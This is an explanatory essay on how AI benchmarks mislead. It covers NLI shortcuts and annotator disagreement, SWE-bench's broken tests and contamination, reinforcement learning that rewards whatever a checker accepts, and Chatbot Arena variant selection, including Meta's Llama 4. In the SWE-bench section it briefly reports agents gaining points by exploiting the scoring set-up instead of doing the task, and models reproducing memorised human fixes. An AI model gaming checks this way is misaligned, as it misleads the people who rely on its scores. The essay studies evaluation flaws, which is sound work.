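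The clues are hard to remove afterwards. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. Checking the labels more carefully would not help, because they are mostly correct. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the telltale words across the three labels instead.

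### When the words overlap

A classifier that reads only one sentence of each pair cannot reveal shortcuts that depend on both. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge." A system could get this right by noticing that every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but it would then also wrongly answer "entailment" when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge." McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training set that support this word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it, so a system that learned the rule would seldom be wrong on those pairs.

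The HANS test contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The overlap rule gives the right answer for half of them. In some pairs, the second sentence reuses words scattered through the first. In others, it is an unbroken run of words from the first, as when "The actor danced" follows "The doctor near the actor danced." In a third group, it is a complete clause from the first, as when "The artist slept" follows "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

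The strongest of the four systems tested on HANS was BERT, a Google language model given further training on MultiNLI. It scored 84% on MultiNLI and at least 95% on the HANS pairs that fit the rule. On the pairs that break the rule, its accuracy was 16% for scattered words, 4% for unbroken runs and 16% for clauses, where guessing would have given 50%. It got every pair wrong when the two sentences differed only by a swap of subject and object.

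HANS is also harder than MultiNLI for people. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded more than half of them for failing simple checks. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers scored about the same on both halves of the test (75% and 77%), so they were evidently not following the overlap rule.

McCoy and colleagues next added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and BERT's score on HANS rose to almost 100%. When they left some sentence types out of the added material, the results were mixed. BERT learned that "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not establish that the lawyer saw the banker, and its accuracy on such sentences rose from 22% to 98%. On sentences with verbs like "remembered", where the inference does hold, its accuracy fell from 99% to 43%. On passive sentences that do entail the active version, such as the one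 about the judge and the actor above, it fell from 100% to 0%. BERT had seen many passives for which the right answer was no, and had perhaps learned a new shortcut of answering no to all of them.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

By then such tests had become the standard measure of language understanding. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined MultiNLI with other existing tasks in *GLUE*, which gave each system a single overall score. They wanted to reward systems whose knowledge of language carried over from one task to another. Raji and colleagues describe how the field came to treat GLUE as a general marker of its progress.

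A little over a year after GLUE appeared, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best scores were already above those of non-experts, and offered a harder set of tasks as a replacement. In January 2021, about 20 months later, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score on SuperGLUE. The HANS results came out a few months before SuperGLUE, so one of the field's best models could not tell who had paid whom at a time when scores on the field's main test were approaching human level.

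### A hundred labels for one item

SNLI and MultiNLI reduce five people's answers to one gold label, which makes sense if the outvoted workers were careless or mistaken. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested that assumption by collecting 50 judgements per pair on a graded scale. Disagreement that is only noise should fade as more people answer or as they learn more about the context, but it very often persisted in both cases. The uncertainty in the predictions of systems at the time did not resemble the disagreement among people.

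Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels per item for a dataset called ChaosNLI, described in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. The dataset includes 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the original five labels had agreed. Workers first had to pass a test on clear-cut pairs, and were given more such pairs as they worked. Anyone who did badly on these could not continue, so carelessness is unlikely to explain much of the remaining disagreement.

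In one pair, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached. The second is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Three of the original workers chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the gold label was entailment. Of the 100 new workers, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Presumably half of them took gliding under a parachute to be a safe way of coming down, and the other half noticed that the caption does not mention a landing. Both readings are reasonable. If a population is evenly divided between two answers, a random group of five will favor entailment half the time, so chance effectively decided the gold label. A system that answers neutral is marked wrong even though half of the new workers gave that answer, and the label does not show that readers are divided.

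Sometimes the original majority was unrepresentative. Another caption describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the original workers decided by three to two that she must be listening to music. Of the new workers, 93 called this neutral. Nie and colleagues had chosen pairs that people disagreed about, and the majority changed on 25% of those from SNLI and 32% of those from MultiNLI. The changed pairs make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full sets.

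They then compared the probabilities that systems gave to the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)), where KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ)

Here p is the human distribution, q is the system's, and m is their average. The distance is 0 when p and q are identical and 1 when they have no label in common.

| Source of the answers | Distance from people, SNLI pairs | Distance from people, MultiNLI pairs | Agreement with the new majority, MultiNLI pairs (%) |
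|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each label | 0.383 | 0.302 | – |
| BERT, smaller version | 0.235 | 0.306 | 56 |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 0.221 | 0.311 | 64 |
| A second group of 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 | 86 |

On the MultiNLI pairs, both systems were slightly further from the human distribution than a program that gives every label the same probability. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, picked the majority answer more often than BERT but was no better at matching the spread of human answers. Log-loss rewards a model for learning label frequencies, but only across items that it cannot tell apart. Most training pairs carry a single label, and a large network can learn many of them individually, which may have led these systems to assign too much probability to one answer.

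The results also suggest that gaining the last few points on such a benchmark depends in large part on guessing which answer most of a small panel happened to choose. The systems matched the majority about 90% of the time on the items where people agreed most, but most of the systems stayed below 60% where people agreed least. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore on items like the parachute.

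### One label or many

Buying one label per item can be better than buying several, even though the discussion above seems to favor more labels. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves this result, mentioned in connection with ImageNet, for cases where the label budget is fixed and the aim is to find the better of two systems on a yes-or-no task.

With a fixed labeling budget, single labels on many items can compare two systems more reliably than majority votes on fewer items. Suppose two systems disagree on 10% of items and the better one is right on 60% of those, which makes it two points more accurate overall. Annotators are right 80% of the time, and there is money for 3,000 labels. With one label each for 3,000 items, the systems differ on about 300, and the label matches the better system's answer on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of them. With three labels each for 1,000 items,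 a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time and matches the better system on about 58% of the items where the two differ, but there are only about 100 such items. The better system therefore comes out ahead about 98% of the time with single labels and about 94% of the time with majority votes.

This is compatible with ChaosNLI, which has a different aim. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has a right answer that annotators sometimes miss, and they only want to know which system gives that answer more often. The parachute item may have no right answer. Learning how people divide on it requires asking many of them, since one label looks the same whether they split 50 to 50 or 99 to 1.

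Single labels can even help compare how well systems match a distribution of human answers, if the metric is log-loss. On items that split evenly between two answers, a system that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 whichever label is recorded. A system that is 90% sure of entailment has a loss of 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, an average of 1.20. The first system will therefore score better over enough items, even with only one label per item. But nobody could tell from single labels alone which items divide people, or that 0.69 is the lowest possible average loss on the evenly split ones.

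### Do current models predict disagreement?

Some researchers now make disagreement the target. *Learning With Disagreements* is a series of public contests that keep every annotator's answer for scoring. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third contest, which added language inference. In one part, systems predict the share of people who chose each label. One measure of error is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. In the parachute example, a system that gave entailment a share of 1 would be off by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and one that predicted a 60 to 40 split would be off by 0.2.

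The other part requires systems to predict which label each annotator chose. This is stricter, because a system could correctly predict an even split and still get every annotator's label wrong. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) at Utrecht University gave large language models examples of annotators' labels in the prompt and asked them to predict further ones. They report that this predicts individuals' labels effectively, and that adding up the predictions gives competitive estimates of the overall shares. A system that predicts a person's labels from their earlier ones could still be using a shortcut, such as noticing that the person often chooses "neutral".

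Models that reason at length before answering may be worse at predicting disagreement. Developers train many of them on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and reward the model for getting it right. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using reasoning in 60 experimental set-ups across three tasks. Reasoning learned through this kind of training made predictions of disagreement worse. Models tuned on human feedback did better when the researchers asked them to write out their thinking first. Ni and colleagues did not expect the first result, but it fits the earlier point that rewarding one answer can make a model lose the frequencies it learned from text. They warn against replacing human annotators with reasoning models where disagreement matters.

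## SWE-bench and the test that became a training programme

Annotators often disagree about what a sentence implies, which limits what a language inference test can measure. Computer programs seem easier to judge, because anyone can run one and see whether it works. SWE-bench, the best-known test of whether AI systems can repair software, relies on this. The best scores rose from about 2% in 2023 to about 81% in early 2026. OpenAI, which had helped produce the most widely used version, then stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to do the same.

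### From a bug report to a test item

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to read and change, usually on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault files a report, called an issue. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request (PR), and the project's maintainers, who are responsible for the code, decide whether to merge it into the official version. Many pull requests also add tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

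Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark called SWE-bench. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 items.

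For each item, the system receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. The scoring program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the fault is gone. The other group passed both before and after the fix, so it shows whether the patch has broken anything else. The patch has to pass every test in both groups.

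One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, an algebra program. A user reported that a function for reading formulas crashed on (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that formula and compares the output with the correct expression, so a patch can fix the function in any way that produces the right output. Finding the fault is often much of the work, because the average project has 438,000 lines of code and the average human fix changes about 33 of them.

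The tests are hidden from the system while it works on an item, but the tests and the human fix are both on GitHub, where anyone collecting training data can find them.

### From 2% to 81%

The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items when a simple search program chose which files it could read, and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human fix had changed. Later systems were agents, language models that can run commands, look at the results and decide what to do next. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and passes messages between it and the computer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier 300-item version, depending on the scaffold.

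Some items were close to impossible for any system. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, pointed out that the code ignored a setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the project's developers had chosen in a later discussion, which the system had no access to.

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove such items by having 93 software developers check 1,699 of the test's items. Three developers checked each item, and it was dropped if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the sample. The team chose 500 of the remaining items and called the set SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's model GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, against 16% on the original test. Scores rose even among items of similar difficulty, which suggests that the check had removed some impossible items and not just left an easier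 selection. The developers estimated that fewer than a tenth of the 500 items would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

SWE-bench Verified became the usual measure of coding ability when companies announced new models. The best score rose from 74.9% in the second half of 2025 to 80.9% six months later. Changing only the scaffold could make a larger difference. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI in which doing so moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

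### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI withdrew its support for Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. The tests for one of these items, which concerns a program that draws diagrams of code, require a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not mention. For example, one SymPy pull request had repaired three faults, and the item based on it describes only one but tests all three.

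The 59.4% applies only to the audited items, which OpenAI had picked because o3 struggled with them. That is about 82 items, or 16% of the full 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If all 82 were unsolvable, the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could gain only another 2.7 points.

Faulty tests of this kind make scores too low, but OpenAI also found contamination, which makes them too high. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web-programming project the item came from, had added a setting with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

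OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every item, over up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the issue for some items. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only an item's ID, produced both. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away the answers. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the answers during training, but not how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may also have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since contamination can raise its rivals' scores. That is a reason for caution, although OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 was among the three models.

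OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Pro comes from the company Scale AI, and its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers had found 249. OpenAI retracted its recommendation, five months after making it. A separate audit by a contributor to the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that between 15% and 24% of cases were unsolvable.

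The best score on Pro is hard to reconcile with the number of broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 tasks solved. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. OpenAI found that some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, but the agents put only about 30 tasks in that category. The model must have passed at least 26 others, whose faulty instructions or tests should have made it harder for a correct solution to pass. It may have remembered what the tests required or guessed it from the project's conventions. The audit may also have wrongly marked some tasks as broken.

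Developers have kept reporting scores on these tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported SWE-bench scores, with footnotes about possible memorisation, when they announced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Companies also publish results on internal tests that outsiders cannot examine, such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)". Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of how people checked the benchmark, what they removed and the assumptions built into the hidden tests. He notes that OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks.

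### Remembering answers and practising the task

A score can rise faster than the ability behind it in at least three ways. The system may have seen the answers, may have practised the kind of task the test uses, or may have been rewarded in training for anything the checker accepts.

Contamination is the easiest of these to define and, in principle, to look for. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) compares 1,535 tasks for training agents with 3,251 items from existing benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and paraphrases. A careful check like this can find copied items, but it can't measure how far the training tasks, all of them new, have prepared the model for the benchmark's style of question.

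*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) treats this kind of preparation as a separate source of inflated scores. The preparation can be quite deliberate. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that measures how closely each of 10 million sampled documents resembles individual benchmark questions, trains a classifier to predict this resemblance for all the available text, and uses the predictions to choose the model's pretraining data. Even the best matches resemble the questions only moderately, so the method seems to work without copying the test.

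Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried giving language models equal practice in order to compare them, as Hardt recommends. They do not regard training for the task as cheating. Their two benchmarks were MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which consists of school-level arithmetic word problems.

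The preprint *Training on the Test Task* (2024) compares 56 language models, divided into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Among models that had used the same amount of computing power in their initial training, the newer ones scored an average of 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same amount of further training on material for the task being tested, the newer models' lead disappeared.

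An invented example shows why equal practice is informative. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and manages to turn what it knows into the right letter a share f of the time. On all the other questions it guesses among four options. Its score is then

score = kf + (1 − kf)/4

An old model with k = 0.6 and f = 0.8 scores 61%. A new model with the same knowledge but more practice on multiple-choice questions, so that f = 0.95, scores 68%. Giving the old model equal practice raises its f to 0.95 and closes the 7-point gap. If the new model instead has more knowledge than the old one (k = 0.7) but no more practice, it scores 67%. After equal practice, it scores 75% and the old model 68%, so the gap remains. Equal practice therefore separates two kinds of new model that at first scored almost the same.

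The same procedure changed how MMLU scores varied with model size. Small models had seemed to do no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, when scores suddenly rose. After practice, accuracy began to rise at much smaller sizes. The smaller models had apparently learned some of the relevant material but could not use it to answer questions in the test's format.

Newer models can still be better than older ones, because these results compare models with equal computing power and developers have gone on to use much more of it. On GSM8K, the extra training may also have given the older models some of the ability itself, since practising arithmetic problems is partly how one learns arithmetic. Practice for the other benchmark, which involves choosing among four letters, adds little to anyone's knowledge of law or chemistry.

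Equal practice needs suitable training material, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead trains each model on one example, then lets it practise on the benchmark itself. Before this, models ranked differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another arithmetic benchmark. Afterwards the rankings were much more alike, as one would expect if some of the original differences came from familiarity with one test or the other.

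Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench with 19,000 additional pairs of issues and human fixes for training, and used them to train two models. To avoid contamination, they took these pairs from 37 projects that do not appear in the test, but the data still trains models for the same task. Others have since trained models specifically to resolve issues, as in *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), which reports its results on Verified.

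### Rewarding whatever the checker accepts

In those early efforts, a model learned to imitate patches that people had written. Developers now also use reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers, which needs no human patches. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, giving a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts that beat the average reward more probable and the others less probable. If three attempts in ten pass, the average reward is 0.3, so each success is 0.7 above it and each failure is 0.3 below. Unlike training on human preferences, this method doesn't need people to compare answers, so it can run for as long as there are problems and computers.

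Over many problems, the training raises the expected reward, which for a single problem is

expected reward = Σ P(a) × r(a)

where P(a) is the probability that the model produces attempt a, and r(a) is 1 if the attempt passes every test and 0 if it does not. Suppose two patches both pass. One is tidy, and the other is a tangle that the next programmer will struggle to follow. Each has r = 1, so the sum stays the same if probability moves from the tidy patch to the tangled one. Nothing in the reward favours good code beyond what the tests detect. A correct patch that calls its function by the wrong name has r = 0, and the training makes it less likely.

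Any benchmark that a program can mark can therefore also be used for training, since it already has problems and a checker. Training on the test items would be contamination, but developers can make new items by the same method. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that their method works on any Python project on GitHub with little human effort. They meant this as a way to keep adding fresh items to the test, but it can produce training items just as easily. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for making meaningful benchmarks.

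A model that repairs thousands of faults in unfamiliar code during training presumably gets better at repairing faults. Goodhart's law still applies to the part of the job that the tests leave out. The Decoder reports that agents have also sometimes gained points by exploiting the scoring set-up instead of doing the task.

### What maintainers would merge

A programmer who submits a patch to a real project has to satisfy its maintainers as well as its tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared these two standards. One reason was its finding in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models were solving 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

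METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports on 18 tasks from two large projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and found that none could have been merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four. The sample is small, and the reviewers did not work on the projects they were judging. METR also says that both projects have unusually high standards.

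The second comparison is much stronger. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. They also reviewed 47 original human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written a patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

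Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points lower than the automatic tests' scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some over style or project conventions and others, more seriously, because they broke other code or did not solve the problem in the issue. The results were much the same when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so fussiness about final details does not fully explain the gap.

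METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by the automatic tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers' verdicts (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

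Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both the tests and the maintainers' verdicts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks last or joint last. GPT-5 is second by the tests but ties with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the maintainers' verdicts, and METR notes separately that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. METR warns that these estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks do not vary much in length. The large difference between the columns is still reliable, but the exact order of the middle three models is uncertain.

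The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from the maintainers and tries again. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks that better instructions might fix many of the problems. However, the maintainers were lenient in ignoring the lack of new tests in the patches. They also could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human fixes.

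It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Across all five models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference largely disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available when released. The newest of the five dates from September 2025. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the data leave out Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which they found noticeably better in use.

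In June 2026 the company Cognition published FrontierCode, a newer test that scores patches by criteria that maintainers helped to write. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software company's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result on the hardest part, 13.4%. These tasks are deliberately difficult, so the figure cannot be compared with METR's. Once a program can apply maintainers' criteria, developers can train models on those criteria too.

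### Guiding progress and certifying readiness

In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks are often talking about different uses of the same score. A developer can use it as a compass, to check whether this month's model is better than last month's. Someone deciding whether a system is fit for use needs a certificate, so the level of the score has to be meaningful. Koyejo takes the distinction from research on school and social programmes, where evaluators have long separated tests that help to improve a programme from tests that decide whether it works. His main evidence that a benchmark can do one job and fail at the other is ImageNet's second test set, on which the models' scores fell but their order held.

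On this view, the audits and METR's comparisons mainly count against treating a SWE-bench score as proof of what a model can do. A score of 80% does not mean a model can fix 80% of the faults in a real project. But the benchmark was a good guide for improving models for a long time. The rise from 2% to well over half reflected a large improvement, and METR's maintainers also preferred the latest model in their sample to the earliest.

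Koyejo does not think every benchmark is a good compass, however. A benchmark can rank models in the wrong order when some developers have trained for the test more than others, or when scores bunch together near the top. Both had happened to Verified by the time OpenAI gave it up. If GPT-5's fall from second place in METR's table is more than noise, it is an example of a wrong ranking among models with similar test scores.

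Mistakes also harm different people in the two uses. A developer who follows a misleading score wastes some training, and the loss is mostly their own. When a system is wrongly certified as ready because of its score, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in choosing the test. A company can protect itself by trying a coding tool on its own software before relying on it. Regulators often can't do this, and developers have strong reasons to optimise for whatever threshold the rules set.

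Besides tracking progress with SWE-bench, OpenAI used it in 2024 as one of several evaluations to judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its policy on dangerous capabilities. Tests that reject correct patches are a safety problem for that purpose, because they can make a model seem less capable than it is.

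## Chatbot Arena: when human votes are the target

A program can test a software patch, but it can't determine whether a travel plan is sensible or a condolence letter is kind. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public make those judgments. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website in 2023, and it soon became the usual place to compare chatbots. It later became a company called LMArena and is now called Arena.

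### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any request, and the site picks two models to reply, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, for B, for a tie or against both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is difficult to get many different people to apply one marking scheme. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

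Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that had met weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single rating. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, it is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of comparisons. A 200-point lead means winning 76%, and a 10-point lead only 51.4%.

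The site's software chooses the ratings that minimize log-loss over all recorded votes. It can then rank models that voters have never compared directly. If model A beats model B 64% of the time and B beats model C 64% of the time, A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time.

This works well only if one number is enough to describe a model. When Chiang and colleagues had a language model judge GPT-4 against Meta's Llama 2, the results varied widely by topic. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% of those on film recommendations. A model's rating is therefore an average over the questions visitors happen to ask.

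### Choosing the best of many variants

Ratings also contain sampling error. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate equals about 7 rating points. After 1,200 votes, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.4 percentage points, so the rating has an error of about 10 points.

Suppose a company tests ten variants of a model, all with a true rating of 1,200, and each measured rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The ten ratings will average about 1,200, but the highest can be expected to be about 1,215, because the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A company that publishes only the highest-rated variant gains about 15 points without improving anything. With 27 variants, it would gain about 20.

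Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test variants privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the results they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. They identified each variant's maker by asking the model, so some attributions may be wrong. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

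They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two scores were within their margins of error, which were about 20 points either way. The reply is correct, since a margin of 20 points implies a standard error of about 10, and two identical models with that error will differ by about 11 points on average. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks the higher score exploits this noise.

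The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues summarize their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Its own analysis gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method above gives about 14 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, so Arena's figure is plausible.

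Arena adds that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If the winning variant's first 1,200 votes overstate its rating by 15 points, 1,200 new votes will roughly halve the error, and 10,800 new votes will reduce it to about 1.5 points. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit private testing, perhaps to three variants at a time.

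Part of the advantage remains after new votes, because a company's variants usually differ in their true ratings. Suppose those ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10. The highest-scoring of ten variants will then score about 34 points above average, and about 28 of those points will be real and will remain however many people vote. Arena considers such gains legitimate, and says that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Whether Arena does this depends on how closely voters' preferences match what makes a model good.

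### Practising on the voters' requests

Each comparison also gives a company a sample of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of this data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena complained that the researchers had undercounted open models and put their share at 40.9%. But adding the researchers' separate figure of 8.9% for fully open-source models brings their total to 38.6%, close to Arena's count. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that any developer may submit variants if the site has capacity.

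Old requests help a company prepare for new ones because some are repeated. Of the requests that Singh and colleagues received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how useful such data might be, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data mixes containing different shares of Arena data. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge.

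| Arena data in the training mix (%) | Wins on ArenaHard (%) | Score on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

Wins on ArenaHard more than doubled, but scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, did not improve. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on Arena's site. ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but the correlation may be weaker for models trained on Arena data. The extra wins may still reflect a real improvement, since a model can get better at explaining things without scoring higher on a knowledge test.

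Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a retired model's rating reflects an earlier mix of requests. In the researchers' simulations, these outdated ratings could change the order of the other models too.

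### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, and attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". That score put Maverick second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version that people could download was different.

The Arena responded that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the site and announced a change to its rules. According to dig.watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the downloadable version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies of the experimental one. It ranked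 below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a post quoted in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

In *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Meta's head of generative AI denied that it had trained on test sets. The denial may well be true, because a model can do well on the Arena without leaked answers if visitors like its manner. Luck in choosing among 27 variants is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places, so the experimental version was probably much better at winning votes. But developers who chose Maverick because of its score could not get the version that received that score.

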